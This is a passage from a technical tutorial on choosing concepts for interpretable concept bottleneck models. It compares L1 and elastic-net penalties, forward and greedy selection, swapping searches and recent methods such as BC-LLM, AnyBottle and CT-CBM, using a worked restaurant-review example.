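The penalty depends on the size of a weight, which depends on the scale of the column. Suppose again that 1% of reviews mention food poisoning and that this concept has a correlation of −0.20 with the rating. Its column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for a concept that is true of half the reviews. The rare concept needs a weight five times as large to have the same effect, so its penalty is also five times as large. If we ignore all other concepts, it would enter the model at a penalty strength of 0.02. "Describes friendly staff", with its correlation of 0.30, would enter at 0.15 if it were true of half the reviews.

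The usual remedy is to subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The two concepts then enter at 0.20 and 0.30, in line with their correlations. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a study on images, standardizes its concept scores because its solver assumes standardized input. Dividing a concept's weight by its column's standard deviation gives the effect of a single "yes" on the prediction. An unpenalized weight of −0.20 for food poisoning becomes about −2, which means that a "yes" lowers the predicted rating by about two of the rating's standard deviations.

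### The path of solutions

Lowering the penalty step by step produces a path of models, which usually use more concepts as the penalty falls. Each fit can start from the previous solution, so the whole path takes little more computation than a few separate fits. *Take 5* (2023), another image study, uses a solver from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) that returns such a series of classifiers, each less sparse than the one before. The solver gets exact zeros by shrinking the weights after every gradient step.

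For the running example, with squared loss and standardized columns, we can work out the path by hand. The table's last column gives the R² of an ordinary regression on all the concepts that have entered so far.

| Penalty | Concept that enters | R² after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A "praises the food" | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | B "calls the food delicious" | 0.255 |
| 0.278 | C "describes friendly staff" | 0.317 |
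| 0.24 | D "lists several faults" | 0.375 |
| 0.115 | E "is long and detailed" | 0.692 |

With a budget of two, L1 selects the near-duplicates A and B, even though it takes overlap into account. This happens because the penalty shrinks A's weight, so some of the signal that A should explain is left for B. When the penalty has fallen to 0.30, A's weight is only 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. B correlates with A at 0.90, so A accounts for 0.18 of B's correlation of 0.48 with the rating. The remaining 0.30 is just enough for B to enter. C has only 0.28 left, so it does not enter yet. If A had its full weight of 0.50, B would have only 0.03 left and C would have 0.25.

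If deduplication has already removed B, the first two concepts selected are A and C, with an R² of 0.313. An L1 penalty therefore doesn't replace the need to remove paraphrases first.

The path is also slow to include both D and E. E is uncorrelated with the rating, so it can enter only once D is in the model. D and E alone have an R² of 0.375, the same as the first four concepts on the path. The best set of three is A, D and E, with an R² of 0.625, about twice that of the first three concepts on the path.

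### Refitting without the penalty

The penalty both selects concepts and shrinks their weights, and a reader of the finished model usually wants only the selection. Just before C enters, A has a weight of 0.212 and B has a weight of 0.012, and the model's R² is 0.174. An ordinary regression on the same two concepts gives weights of 0.358 and 0.158 and an R² of 0.255. B's penalized weight is small because B has only just entered the model, but a reader would wrongly conclude from it that B hardly matters.

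It is therefore common to select concepts with L1 and then refit the model on them without it. With a yes/no label, it is safer to keep a small squared penalty in the refit, because the weights of an unpenalized logistic regression grow without limit if the selected concepts separate the two classes perfectly. Refitting corrects the weights but doesn't change which concepts were selected, so A and B remain a poor pair.

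### The elastic net

The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2005, combines the two penalties:

λ [ α Σⱼ |wⱼ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² ]

With α = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and with α = 0 it is the squared penalty alone, known as ridge regression.

The squared term keeps correlated concepts together. If two identical columns need a combined weight of 0.40, the L1 term is 0.40 whether one column carries all the weight or they share it, so the choice is arbitrary under the L1 term alone. The sum of squares is 0.16 for one column and 0.08 for an equal split, so the split has the lower penalty once the squared term is added.

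In the running example with α = 0.5, B enters when the L1 part of the penalty (αλ) falls to 0.447, rather than at 0.30 as under pure L1. C still does not enter until 0.281. When the L1 part is 0.20, the weights of A and B differ by only 0.07, compared with 0.20 under pure L1.

This can help prediction, since two noisy readings of the same property are better than one. It also avoids dropping one of two equally good concepts by accident. In a short list, though, paraphrases take up some of the limited places. Many concept models use an elastic net with α = 0.99, including those by Oikarinen and colleagues and in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. At that value the difference between A and B would be 0.196, so the result is practically the same as with L1 alone.

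### When L1 finds the right concepts

If the label depends on only a few concepts in the pool, L1 can recover exactly those under a condition that Peng Zhao and Bin Yu worked out in 2006. To check it, one regresses each irrelevant concept on the relevant ones, reverses the sign of the coefficient for every relevant concept that lowers the label, and adds up the coefficients. If the absolute value of this sum is below 1 for every irrelevant concept, L1 finds the right set, given enough texts and a suitable penalty. If it is above 1 for any of them, more texts won't reliably help.

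A single paraphrase passes this test. If the rating depended only on A, the sum for B would be 0.90, but this is so close to the limit that excluding B would take many texts.

Compound concepts are worse. Suppose 20% of reviews complain about slow service and 20% independently complain about rude service, and both complaints lower the rating equally. The compound "slow or rude service" has a correlation of 0.67 with each, so the sum is 1.33 and the condition fails. If slow service and rude service each have a correlation of −0.30 with the rating, the compound has −0.40, so it enters first and is the only concept in the model until the penalty falls to 0.10. The two simple concepts enter below that, but the compound keeps some weight at every penalty above zero, although it adds nothing once they are in.

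In practice nobody can check the condition, because that would require knowing the relevant concepts in advance. The condition is still a good reason to remove compounds from the pool before fitting the model.

### Several classes

With several classes, each concept has one weight per class, and there are two ways to penalize them. In the formulas below, c runs over the classes:

separate penalty: λ Σⱼ Σc |wⱼc|

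group penalty: λ Σⱼ √( Σc wⱼc² )

The separate penalty sets individual weights to zero, so a concept can drop out for one class and stay for another. The group penalty treats all of a concept's weights as one unit, so it keeps or removes the concept for all classes at once.

Separate and group penalties also favor different concepts. Take uncorrelated concepts and squared loss again, with each class as a separate target. One concept has a correlation of 0.30 with a single class and none with the others. Another has a correlation of 0.20 with each of four classes. Under separate penalties, they enter at 0.30 and 0.20, so the specialized concept comes first. A group penalty raises the shared concept's entry point to √(4 × 0.04) = 0.40, so it enters before the specialized one.

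Separate penalties became standard through image models. Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ so that each class had 25 to 35 nonzero weights. On ImageNet this gave an accuracy of 71.95%, compared with 76.13% for the original network. The explanation for each class was short, but the model as a whole still used a large set of concepts. A thousand classes with about 30 weights each have about 30,000 nonzero weights in total, an average of between six and seven for each of the model's 4,505 concepts.

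*Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), an early account of the text classifiers by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, uses the same kind of penalty on the final layer. The classifier sets negative concept scores to zero before that layer, so a weight affects the prediction only when the model detects the concept. This makes the weight easier to interpret.

For a budget of k concepts in total, the group penalty is the more natural choice because it applies to whole concepts instead of individual weights. The drawback is that each remaining concept usually has a weight for every class. With two classes, one weight per concept is enough, so there is no need to choose between the penalties.

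### All nonzero weights, or the top k

The fit can be used to select k concepts in two ways. One is to lower the penalty until exactly k weights are nonzero and keep those concepts. The other is to fit with a weaker penalty, rank the concepts by absolute weight and keep the top k. Wang and Paschke use the second for images, ranking each concept by the sum of its absolute weights over all classes. The baseline text method in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) also ranks concepts by absolute weight.

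The two procedures can give quite different results. In the running example, the top two concepts depend on the penalty:

| Penalty | Nonzero weights | Two largest weights | R² of those two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | A, B | A, B | 0.255 |
| 0.20 | A, B, C, D | A, C | 0.313 |
| 0.10 | all five | D, A | 0.308 |
| 0.05 | all five | D, E | 0.375 |

Ranking avoids the near-duplicate here because B never gets a large weight, even though it entered second. With a weak penalty, ranking even finds the best pair. But this depends on knowing the correlations exactly. D and E correlate at 0.92, which makes the standard errors of their weights about 2.5 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. In a small sample, two strongly correlated concepts can get large weights of opposite sign by chance, and the ranking will put them at the top.

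Ranking by weight can also miss a property that several concepts share. If four paraphrases of the most important property split its weight equally, all four may fall below the cutoff. Keeping every concept with a nonzero weight may instead fill four places with the same property. Anyone who ranks by weight should report the penalty along with the budget.

### Setting the penalty

Cross-validation is the standard way to choose λ. It splits the texts into, say, ten parts, fits the path on nine, measures the error on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test part once. The penalty with the lowest average error is called the cross-validation minimum.

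Choosing the penalty by cross-validation is good for prediction but usually keeps too many concepts. With 500 texts and 300 useless concepts, the highest correlation with the outcome by chance is roughly 0.13, so excluding all the useless concepts takes a penalty of about 0.13. But that penalty also takes 0.13 off the weight of every good concept. If a concept has a correlation of 0.30 with the outcome and is uncorrelated with the other concepts, it loses more than 40% of its weight. Cross-validation tends to result in a weaker penalty, which shrinks the good concepts less. With a penalty of 0.09, about 13 of the 300 useless concepts would be selected.

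The one-standard-error rule is more cautious. It takes the strongest penalty whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. In this invented example, the standard error at the minimum is 1.2 percentage points:

| Concepts kept | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|
| 6 | 21.4% |
| 11 | 19.6% |
| 19 | 18.9% |
| 42 | 18.5% |

The error is lowest with 42 concepts. The one-standard-error rule allows errors of up to 19.7%, so it selects the model with 11 concepts. This rule is only a convention. With few texts, the standard error is large, so the rule can select a very small model.

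Another option is to measure the error of the refitted models instead of the penalized ones. The penalty then does not have to be weak to protect the good concepts. But the selection has to be repeated inside each fold, using only the training texts. If the test texts are also used to select the concepts, the measured error will be too low.

Many people who build concept models choose λ to reach a target number of concepts, k, instead of using cross-validation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tunes λ to a desired sparsity, as Oikarinen and colleagues did. A binary search over λ is fast, but it can fail because the number of selected concepts doesn't always rise steadily as λ falls. A concept may drop out when others enter, and two identical columns may enter together. Starting at the strongest penalty and lowering λ until the count first reaches k is more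 dependable. A target count is useful when people can read only a fixed number of concepts, but it doesn't show whether the last concept was worth including.

### What L1 selects from text

Benara and colleagues used a group version of the elastic net to cut their 674 questions to 29. They summarized each brain scan in 100 numbers, and the procedure kept or dropped each question for all 100 at once. They tried 20 penalties between 0.001 and 1 and refitted the model on the remaining questions with ridge regression. The predictions from the 29 questions had an average correlation of 0.122 with one subject's measured responses, just above the older model's 0.118. With all 674 questions, the correlation was about 0.14, so pruning reduced accuracy somewhat.

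Several of the 29 questions are near-duplicates. One asks whether the sentence mentions a specific location or place, and another whether it references one. Three more ask about dialogue. The two location questions have almost identical importance in the final model (0.547 and 0.545, where the top question has 1), as one would expect from a squared penalty, which splits the weight between paraphrases.

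Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, select the columns before naming them, reversing the usual order. Their system, HypotheSAEs, trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, producing up to 4,096 unnamed columns. An L1 regression then selects columns, using binary search to find the penalty that leaves exactly the desired number (20 in their main experiments). GPT-4o then reads example texts for each selected column and describes what they have in common. Selecting first saves a great deal of scoring. Movva and colleagues report that HypotheSAEs needed about $1 and 20 minutes for 200,000 Yelp reviews, compared with over $500 and 78 hours for rival methods that score their candidates on every training text.

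They tested the named concepts on new texts in three tasks: predicting Yelp ratings, clicks on headlines, and the party of a speaker in Congress. Of the 60 concepts, 45 had a statistically significant weight in a joint regression, compared with 24 for the best rival. The 20 concepts for Yelp reached an R² of 0.76.

Movva and colleagues count significant concepts in order to penalize redundancy, but the count does so only weakly. Of the 15 significant Yelp concepts, six are complaints about staff or service, such as "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff", and two others mention enthusiastic exclamation marks. With 10,000 test reviews, even a small separate contribution is significant, so a concept can be counted even if it adds little new information.

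Selecting first is also risky because the name may not match the column. On Yelp, R² fell by 0.06 when the scores for the named concepts replaced the original columns. In a separate experiment, Movva and colleagues generated ten names for each column. R² was 0.76 with the best-matching names and 0.61 with the worst-matching ones.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* by checking the names before the selection. They have a language model describe each autoencoder feature, then test whether the description predicts how strongly the feature responds to other texts. Only features that pass a threshold go into an L1-penalized logistic regression, which separates AI-written from human text. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one. On a test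 set unlike the training texts, the filter lowered the AUC from 95.9% to 95.3% with autoencoders adapted to the task, and from 94.2% to 88.2% with the original autoencoders. A fine-tuned neural detector had an AUC of 85.6%.

### Selecting within groups of texts

A concept may predict the label only because both depend on something else. In an example from Xu and colleagues, mentions of national parks in Congress predict a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although the topic isn't partisan in itself. An ordinary L1 fit would select this concept. Xu and colleagues therefore let the researcher name a covariate, such as policy area or time period, and they look for concepts that separate the labels among texts with the same covariate value. Both of their methods start from autoencoder features, as in HypotheSAEs.

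One method subtracts each group's average from the concept scores and labels of the texts in that group, so that only differences within groups remain. It also gives texts from small groups more weight, then runs the L1 regression as usual. In restaurant reviews, "mentions the wine list" might predict high ratings only because expensive restaurants get more stars. Subtracting the averages for each price range would remove that effect.

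The averages can't help when a concept has opposite effects in different groups. For example, casual service may please guests in a diner and annoy them in an expensive restaurant. For such cases, the other method adds a column for each product of a concept and a covariate, so that the concept's weight can differ between groups. It then ranks each concept by its largest absolute weight, whether overall or in a product. With 300 concepts and five covariates, the products add 1,500 columns to the table, and those for a rare covariate are almost all zeros.

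Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of bills from Congress in which they had planted differences. A language model rated from 0 to 1 how well the selected concepts matched the planted differences. When the relevant topics became rare, the score of ordinary L1 selection fell from 0.56 to 0.39, while the method with group averages stayed between 0.70 and 0.73. The method with product columns did no better than ordinary L1 in this test, but it was the only one to improve on ordinary L1 when the differences changed direction between two time periods (0.60 against 0.48). The right choice therefore depends on whether one expects such reversals, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that reversals are rare in practice.

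They also asked experts to judge results from speeches in Congress and transcripts of math lessons. On the lessons, ordinary L1 selected a concept about using management language to enforce compliance. The method with group averages, which adjusted for classroom management, found one about students explaining ideas to each other. Among the concepts that only one method found, the experts rated those from the adjusted method as more helpful (3.10 against 2.50 on a five-point scale). This is weaker evidence than the tests with planted differences because it covers only five concepts per method and two experts per dataset.

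## Selecting one concept at a time

In the running example, L1 with a budget of two selected the near-duplicates "praises the food" (A) and "calls the food delicious" (B). Forward selection avoids this by adding one concept at a time and refitting the model without a penalty after each addition, so A explains as much of the rating as it can before the next concept is added.

### Forward selection

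The procedure starts with an empty set and a budget of k:

1. For each remaining candidate, fit a model on the concepts selected so far plus that candidate.
2. Add the candidate whose model fits best.
3. Measure the new model's error on held-out texts. If the error has stopped falling, return to the previous set and finish. Otherwise repeat from step 1 until the set has k concepts.

For the running example, this table lists how much each candidate would add to R² in each round:

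| Already selected | A | B | C | D | E | R² after the best addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.250 |
| A | – | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.313 |
| A, C | – | 0.004 | – | 0.058 | 0 | 0.371 |
| A, C, D | – | 0.004 | – | – | 0.317 | 0.688 |

Forward selection picks A and then "describes friendly staff" (C). It skips B, which would add only 0.0047 to R². After two rounds, R² is 0.313, compared with 0.255 for the first two concepts on the L1 path. After four rounds, it is 0.688, compared with 0.375 for the first four.

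Deciding when to stop adding concepts requires held-out texts, because an extra concept never worsens the fit on the training texts. With 500 training texts, the best of 300 useless concepts has a correlation of about 0.13, by chance, with the variation still unexplained. Adding that concept explains about 1.7% of the remaining variation in the training texts and raises the error on new texts by roughly as much.

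The held-out texts should be used only to decide when to stop. If they are also used to choose the concept in step 2, the best of 300 candidates will usually look useful on them by chance, and the search will run too long. An unbiased estimate of the final accuracy requires a third set of texts that was not used to choose concepts or to decide when to stop.

Stopping at the first round without improvement is risky too. In the example, "lists several faults" (D) adds only 0.058 in the third round, but including it allows "is long and detailed" (E) to add 0.317 in the fourth. With 50 held-out texts, the gain from D has a standard error of about 0.055, so the measured error has roughly a one-in-seven chance of rising, which would end the search just before its most useful step. It is safer to continue for several rounds after the last improvement and then return to the best set.

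Choosing k concepts from m takes km − k(k − 1)/2 fits, or 2,955 for ten concepts out of 300. A logistic regression with ten columns usually takes milliseconds to fit, so the search takes far less time than scoring the concepts did. The number of fits matters more if each one trains a neural network.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit, a method from signal processing, is similar to forward selection but takes less computation because it doesn't fit a model for every candidate. At each step, it adds the candidate that correlates most strongly with the residual, which is the part of the label that the current model fails to predict. It then refits the model on all selected concepts and computes a new residual. Selecting ten concepts from 300 takes only ten fits and 2,955 correlations, which are much quicker to compute than fits.

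In the running example, the residual after A has a covariance of 0.03 with B, 0.25 with C, −0.24 with D and 0 with E, so C enters next. D and E follow, in the same order as in forward selection.

The two methods can disagree when a candidate overlaps with concepts already in the model. For linear regression with standardized columns, the exact gain from adding concept j is

gain = (covariance of j with the residual)² / (1 − Rⱼ²)

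where Rⱼ² is the share of concept j's own variation that the selected concepts predict. Forward selection uses the whole formula, while orthogonal matching pursuit uses only the numerator. For E in the fourth round, the numerator is 0.221² = 0.049 and the denominator is 0.154, because D already predicts most of E. The real gain is therefore more than six times what the numerator suggests. If the pool also contained a concept that correlated with the rating at 0.23 and with nothing else, orthogonal matching pursuit would add that concept before E and gain 0.053 instead of 0.317.

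For a yes/no label, the residual is the label minus the predicted probability. The score is the average product of this residual and the concept score, which also determines when a concept enters an L1 fit. The procedure can also work without labels, using text embeddings in their place.

### Why greedy search misses the best pair

Both methods are greedy, meaning they take the best next step and never reconsider it. With a budget of two, they return A and C, although D and E together have an R² of 0.375. They miss this pair because D alone is weaker than A, B and C, and E adds nothing until D is in the model. The guarantees for some greedy searches assume that a concept's marginal gain never grows as the set grows. E violates this assumption because its gain rises from 0 to 0.317 once D is added.

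The pair works because length predicts about 85% of the variation in D. The remaining 15% reflects how many faults a review lists for its length, and it correlates with the rating at −0.61, compared with −0.24 for D as a whole. Other columns that measure how much content a text has, or how readily the language model answers yes, can help in the same way as E.

General topics can do this too. Suppose four in ten reviews mention the price, half calling it fair and half complaining about it, and praise raises the rating as much as a complaint lowers it. "Mentions the price" then has no correlation with the rating. But if opinions about the price account for 40% of the variation in ratings, "calls the price fair" has an R² of 0.25 alone and 0.40 together with "mentions the price", because a review that mentions the price without calling it fair must be complaining. Forward selection can find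 this pair because "calls the price fair" is predictive enough to be selected on its own. Scoring opinions about the price from −1 for a complaint to +1 for praise would make the second concept unnecessary.

Pairs are hardest to find when both concepts look useless alone. If two concepts have correlations of 0.10 and −0.10 with the rating and 0.95 with each other, each alone has an R² of 0.01, but together they have an R² of 0.40. In a sample of 500 texts, neither concept alone would stand out from the noise.

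These pairs are also sensitive to errors in the language model's answers, so missing them matters less than the example suggests. Suppose all the columns hold yes/no answers, each concept is true of half the texts, and the language model gets 1% of the answers wrong at random. The R² of D and E then falls from 0.375 to 0.252, while that of A and C falls only from 0.313 to 0.302. With 5% wrong answers, the R² is 0.105 for D and E and 0.257 for A and C. The useful part of D is what remains after subtracting most of E, so even small errors in either column can obscure it.

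### Removing and swapping concepts

Backward elimination starts with the whole pool and repeatedly removes the concept whose removal reduces the model's performance least. In the running example, all five concepts together reach 0.692. Removing B lowers this by 0.004, removing C lowers it by a further 0.063, and removing A lowers it by a further 0.250, which leaves D and E. Backward elimination here finds the best sets of four, three and two concepts, but not the best single concept. It keeps D, which reaches only 0.058, although A alone reaches 0.250.

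It finds D and E because it judges each concept while its partner is still in the model. Its drawback is that it must start from a model containing every candidate. Going from 300 concepts to ten takes 45,095 fits if each possible removal gets its own fit. Linear regression needs only one fit per round, because the loss from removing concept j is its squared weight times 1 − Rⱼ², where Rⱼ² is now computed using all the other concepts in the model.

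No shortcut helps when there are more concepts than texts. With 300 candidates and the 250 training texts that Ludan and colleagues used for most of their datasets, the full regression can usually fit the labels perfectly, and it still can after any one concept is removed, so the first removals would be arbitrary. A compromise is to select forward past the budget, say to 30 concepts, and then eliminate backward to ten. In the running example, selecting forward to four concepts and then eliminating two leaves D and E.

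*ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a greedy search with pruning to look for the smallest set of concepts from which its model can reconstruct the other concepts and still classify as accurately as before. The search tries concepts in ranked order, and the ranking favors those that strongly affect the prediction and are hard to replace with other concepts. The experiments used images and synthetic data. For single classes, the sets averaged 6.6 of 24 concepts on pictures of blood cells and 8.4 of 112 on pictures of birds, although the search found no sufficient set for 34 of the 200 bird species. The bird sets separated each species from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model was given the true values of the selected concepts in that test, so the figure doesn't account for errors in detecting them.

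Swapping is the other common fix. After forward selection finishes, the algorithm tries replacing each selected concept with each candidate outside the set, makes the best replacement, and repeats until no replacement helps. With ten concepts selected from 300, each round requires fitting 2,900 models.

In the running example, swapping works with a budget of three. Forward selection returns A, C and D (0.371), and replacing C with E gives the best set (0.625). Swapping fails with a budget of two because no single replacement improves on A and C, so the search would have to replace both concepts at once. For ten concepts out of 300, there are about 1.9 million ways to replace two, and few people would try them all. Starting again from a different set takes less computation. A search that starts from A and D, which is only slightly worse than A and C (0.308), reaches D and E in a single swap.

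### Swaps with a statistical test

A search can also leave a dead end by accepting a slightly worse set now and then. Feng and colleagues do this in BC-LLM, their system for swapping concepts. Before the search, the language model lists short phrases that describe each text, such as "chronic kidney disease" for a clinical note. A single replacement then works as follows:

1. Drop one concept and split the texts at random into two halves.
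2. On one half, fit a model to the remaining concepts and the short phrases. The phrases with the largest weights indicate what the remaining concepts leave out.
3. Show these phrases to the language model and ask for ten replacement concepts, each with an estimate of how probable it is.
4. Score the ten candidates on all texts and use the other half to decide whether one of them should replace the dropped concept.

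For a single candidate, the decision rule is

probability of accepting = min(1, p(held-out labels | new set) / p(held-out labels | old set))

Both probabilities average over the weights that are plausible given the first half of the texts. The new set always replaces the old one if it makes the held-out labels more probable, and does so half the time if it makes them half as probable. With ten candidates, the system first draws one at random, favoring those that fit the held-out labels well and those to which the language model gave high probability, and adjusts the ratio to account for this preference.

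The split is a compromise, because a language model that sees no data proposes many irrelevant concepts, while showing it all the data leaves no independent evidence for rejecting bad proposals. Feng and colleagues found that an even split worked well.

In the running example, random acceptance can let the search get from A and C to D and E. Suppose there are 250 held-out texts, the correlations in them match the table, and the language model proposes replacing C with D. This replacement lowers R² by about 0.005, which makes the held-out labels about 0.37 times as probable, so the search accepts it about 37% of the time. If the model then proposes replacing A with E, the search always accepts. But with 2,500 held-out texts, the chance of accepting the first replacement is only about 1 in 20,000. More data strengthens the evidence that A and C are better than A and D, so the search is more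 likely to get stuck at A and C.

Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search ends up spending nearly all its time on the best concept sets as the number of texts grows, even if the language model's proposals are poorly calibrated. The theorem covers the search's long-run behavior, not how many rounds it takes to get there. In the experiments, the search went through the concepts only five times, and the first pass was greedy.

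In their test on clinical notes, Feng and colleagues generated a yes/no outcome from five known facts about each patient: alcohol, smoking, recreational drugs, unemployment and retirement. Each method could use six concepts. With 400 training notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that received the true concepts. It also recovered more of the true concepts than either of two simpler methods. One asked the language model for concepts only once, after showing it the most predictive phrases. The other added concepts one by one after showing the language model a few misclassified notes, and could not revise earlier choices.

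They also tried to improve a hospital's model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. The existing model used laboratory values and similar data and had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four concepts from clinical notes raised the AUC to 0.64 when BC-LLM chose the concepts, but gave 0.59 with either simpler method. With 500 test patients, the 95% interval for BC-LLM runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so the difference could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated how predictive they thought the concepts were on a scale from 1 to 3. The concepts from BC-LLM averaged 2.5, and those from the other methods averaged at most 2.1.

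These results favor revising concepts over only adding them, but they don't isolate the effect of revision, because BC-LLM also gives the language model a summary of half the texts, while the method that only adds concepts shows it just a few errors. Neither text experiment compares BC-LLM with forward selection or L1 on a large fixed pool. The nearest comparison is on images, where BC-LLM distinguished related bird species with 68.0% accuracy, against 55.5% for a model built on a fixed list of 370 concepts.

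BC-LLM also differs from the other methods in that it keeps the last 20 concept sets of the search and averages their predictions. The sets show which concepts are uncertain, such as the interchangeable variants of the smoking concept, but a reader may have to look at more than k concepts to follow a prediction. Using only the best set would avoid this.

### Residuals from a black-box teacher

*AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, adapts orthogonal matching pursuit to a very large pool of unnamed candidates. The candidates are sparse autoencoder features, 64,512 of them in its main text experiments. The method also needs a teacher, a black-box classifier for the same task. For text, this was a small neural network trained on the internal activity of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The student is a linear classifier on the features selected so far. Each round has five steps:

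1. Fit the selected features to the teacher's outputs by least squares and compute the residual, which has one column per class.
2. Pick the texts with the largest residuals (800 for AG News, a dataset of news topics).
3. In each of these texts, find the words or word pieces that influence the teacher's output but not the student's.
4. Make a shortlist of 30 features that are strongly active at those places in several texts.
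5. Add the feature on the shortlist that best matches the residual, and retrain the student.

If c is a feature's column of scores and R is the residual, the score in step 5 is ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖. This is close to a correlation, but the formula doesn't subtract the mean of c. For a column of yes/no answers coded 1 and 0, the score equals the correlation times √(1 − p), up to a constant, where p is the share of yes answers. A concept that is true of 90% of the texts would get only about a third of the score that a correlation would give it, so anyone who uses the formula on such columns should center them first.

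The advantage of using the teacher's outputs instead of the labels is that the outputs are graded, so they show which texts were borderline for the teacher, while a label gives only the class. The final classifier still trains on the real labels. It learns to predict from the first feature alone, from the first two, and so on, so it can use fewer features on easy texts.

The search stops when any of four conditions holds:

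- No candidate passes the filters or scores high enough.
- The student's accuracy on held-out data is within a set tolerance of the teacher's.
- Neither the accuracy nor the share of the teacher's variation explained has improved for a set number of rounds (30 for text).
- The search reaches its limit on rounds (200 for text).

It then returns the set with the best held-out accuracy, which may come from an earlier round.

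An ablation on six image datasets shows what the steps contribute. An ablation removes parts of a method one by one to measure their effect:

| Selection method | Average number of concepts | Accuracy relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 145 | −0.4 points |
| Without prefiltering | 166 | −0.9 points |
| Also without the search for disagreements | 191 | −1.3 points |
| Random selection | 231 | −2.1 points |

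The results differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On pictures of skin lesions, random selection ended 11.7 points below the teacher and the full method 2.2 points below. On the other five datasets, the two were almost equally accurate, each with an average gap of 0.1 points to the teacher, but the full method needed about 85 concepts and random selection about 192.

The text experiments don't include an ablation, but they compare the selected features with a linear classifier on the whole dictionary. On AG News, about 94 features were almost as accurate as the whole dictionary. On PubMed, where the task is to identify the role of a sentence in a medical abstract, 100 features did better than all 25,893 (76.0% against 73.6%).

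A weak teacher limits the student's accuracy. In a second set of text experiments, the teacher was a smaller Gemma model that simply answered a prompt. On AG News, the teacher was about 70% accurate, and the search stopped at 30 features with 70.5% accuracy, while a linear classifier on the full dictionary reached 88.3%. On PubMed, the teacher was only slightly better than guessing, and the student beat it by 16 points but was 27 points below the full-dictionary classifier. A teacher that relies on a misleading shortcut will also steer the selection toward features that reproduce that shortcut.

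As in HypotheSAEs, the features are named only after selection, so a builder can name a hundred of them carefully, but the names may still fit badly. In a test of the fit, a language model described each feature from example texts and then predicted how active it would be on other texts. With the stronger teacher, the predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.47 on AG News and 0.53 on PubMed. On images, one feature named after a fuel nozzle also responded to what were probably parts of chainsaws.

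The residual score works equally well for a pool of named concepts. The search for disagreements is harder to apply to such a pool, because it requires the places in the text where a concept is active, and a yes/no answer about a whole review doesn't include them.

### Adding concepts by importance

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, also start from a black-box classifier, but they rank the concepts once instead of rescoring them after each addition. Their system, CT-CBM, multiplies two numbers for each concept:

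- Importance measures how much the classifier's predictions depend on the concept. To calculate it, the system takes the average embedding of the texts that show the concept and subtracts the average embedding of those that don't. This gives a direction. The concept is important if the parts of the embedding that drive the predictions line up with that direction.
- Identifiability measures how well a simple rule can detect the concept from a text's position along the same direction. The measure is the F1 score, which is high only if the rule finds most of the texts with the concept and raises few false alarms.

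The detection rule puts its cutoff at the median, so it marks half the texts as showing the concept. This penalizes rare concepts. For a concept that is true of 5% of the texts, even a perfect direction gets an F1 score of only 0.18, while a concept that is true of half the texts can reach 1. A rare concept like "mentions food poisoning" would need a much higher importance than a common one like "describes friendly staff" to get the same rank.

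To limit redundancy, CT-CBM groups concepts that often occur in the same texts. It takes high-scoring concepts from different groups until at least 99% of the training texts contain one or more of them, and then adds one concept per group in each round. A and B would probably share a group, so they wouldn't enter in the same round. The same is true of D and E, however, because the grouping doesn't use the label and so treats useful and useless overlap the same way.

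The stopping rule compares two versions of the model. One predicts only from the concepts, and the other also has a bypass that carries information directly from the embedding to the prediction. The search ends when the concept-only version reaches 95% of the other's accuracy, and the bypass is then discarded. The 5% tolerance is fairly loose, because if the model is 90% accurate with the bypass, the search could end at 85.5% accuracy without it.

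In the main experiments, CT-CBM chose from pools of 41 to 78 concepts. The table shows the results with BERT, a small language model, as the original classifier. The column for all concepts comes from a rival method that trains on every concept in the same pool.

| Dataset | Original classifier | All concepts | CT-CBM | Concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.1% | 90.6% | 12 of 41 |
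| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 18 of 63 |
| Contract clauses | 95.6% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 13 of 78 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 15 of 57 |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 91.6% | 92.7% | 14 of 68 |

Dropping most of the pool lowered performance by at most 0.9 points. On medical abstracts, both concept models scored six points below the original classifier, so the problem there was probably the pool or how the models used it, not the selection. CT-CBM also detected its concepts more accurately than the competing methods did theirs, partly because it had selected concepts that were easy to detect.

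The grouping step shortened the list the most. Without it, CT-CBM kept 19 concepts instead of 12 on AG News, 26 instead of 18 on DBpedia and 24 instead of 14 on film genres, and accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower. Leaving out identifiability changed the number of concepts by no more than two. Bhan and colleagues also report that selecting concepts by their importance scores led to more accurate concept detection than selecting them at random.

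## Balancing discriminativeness and coverage with a submodular objective

CT-CBM limits redundancy with a grouping step separate from its importance score. Another approach combines both goals in one objective. One term rewards concepts that separate the labels, and the other rewards a set that represents the whole pool. If the objective is monotone and submodular, there is a bound on how far greedy selection can fall short of the best possible value.

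### Monotone and submodular objectives

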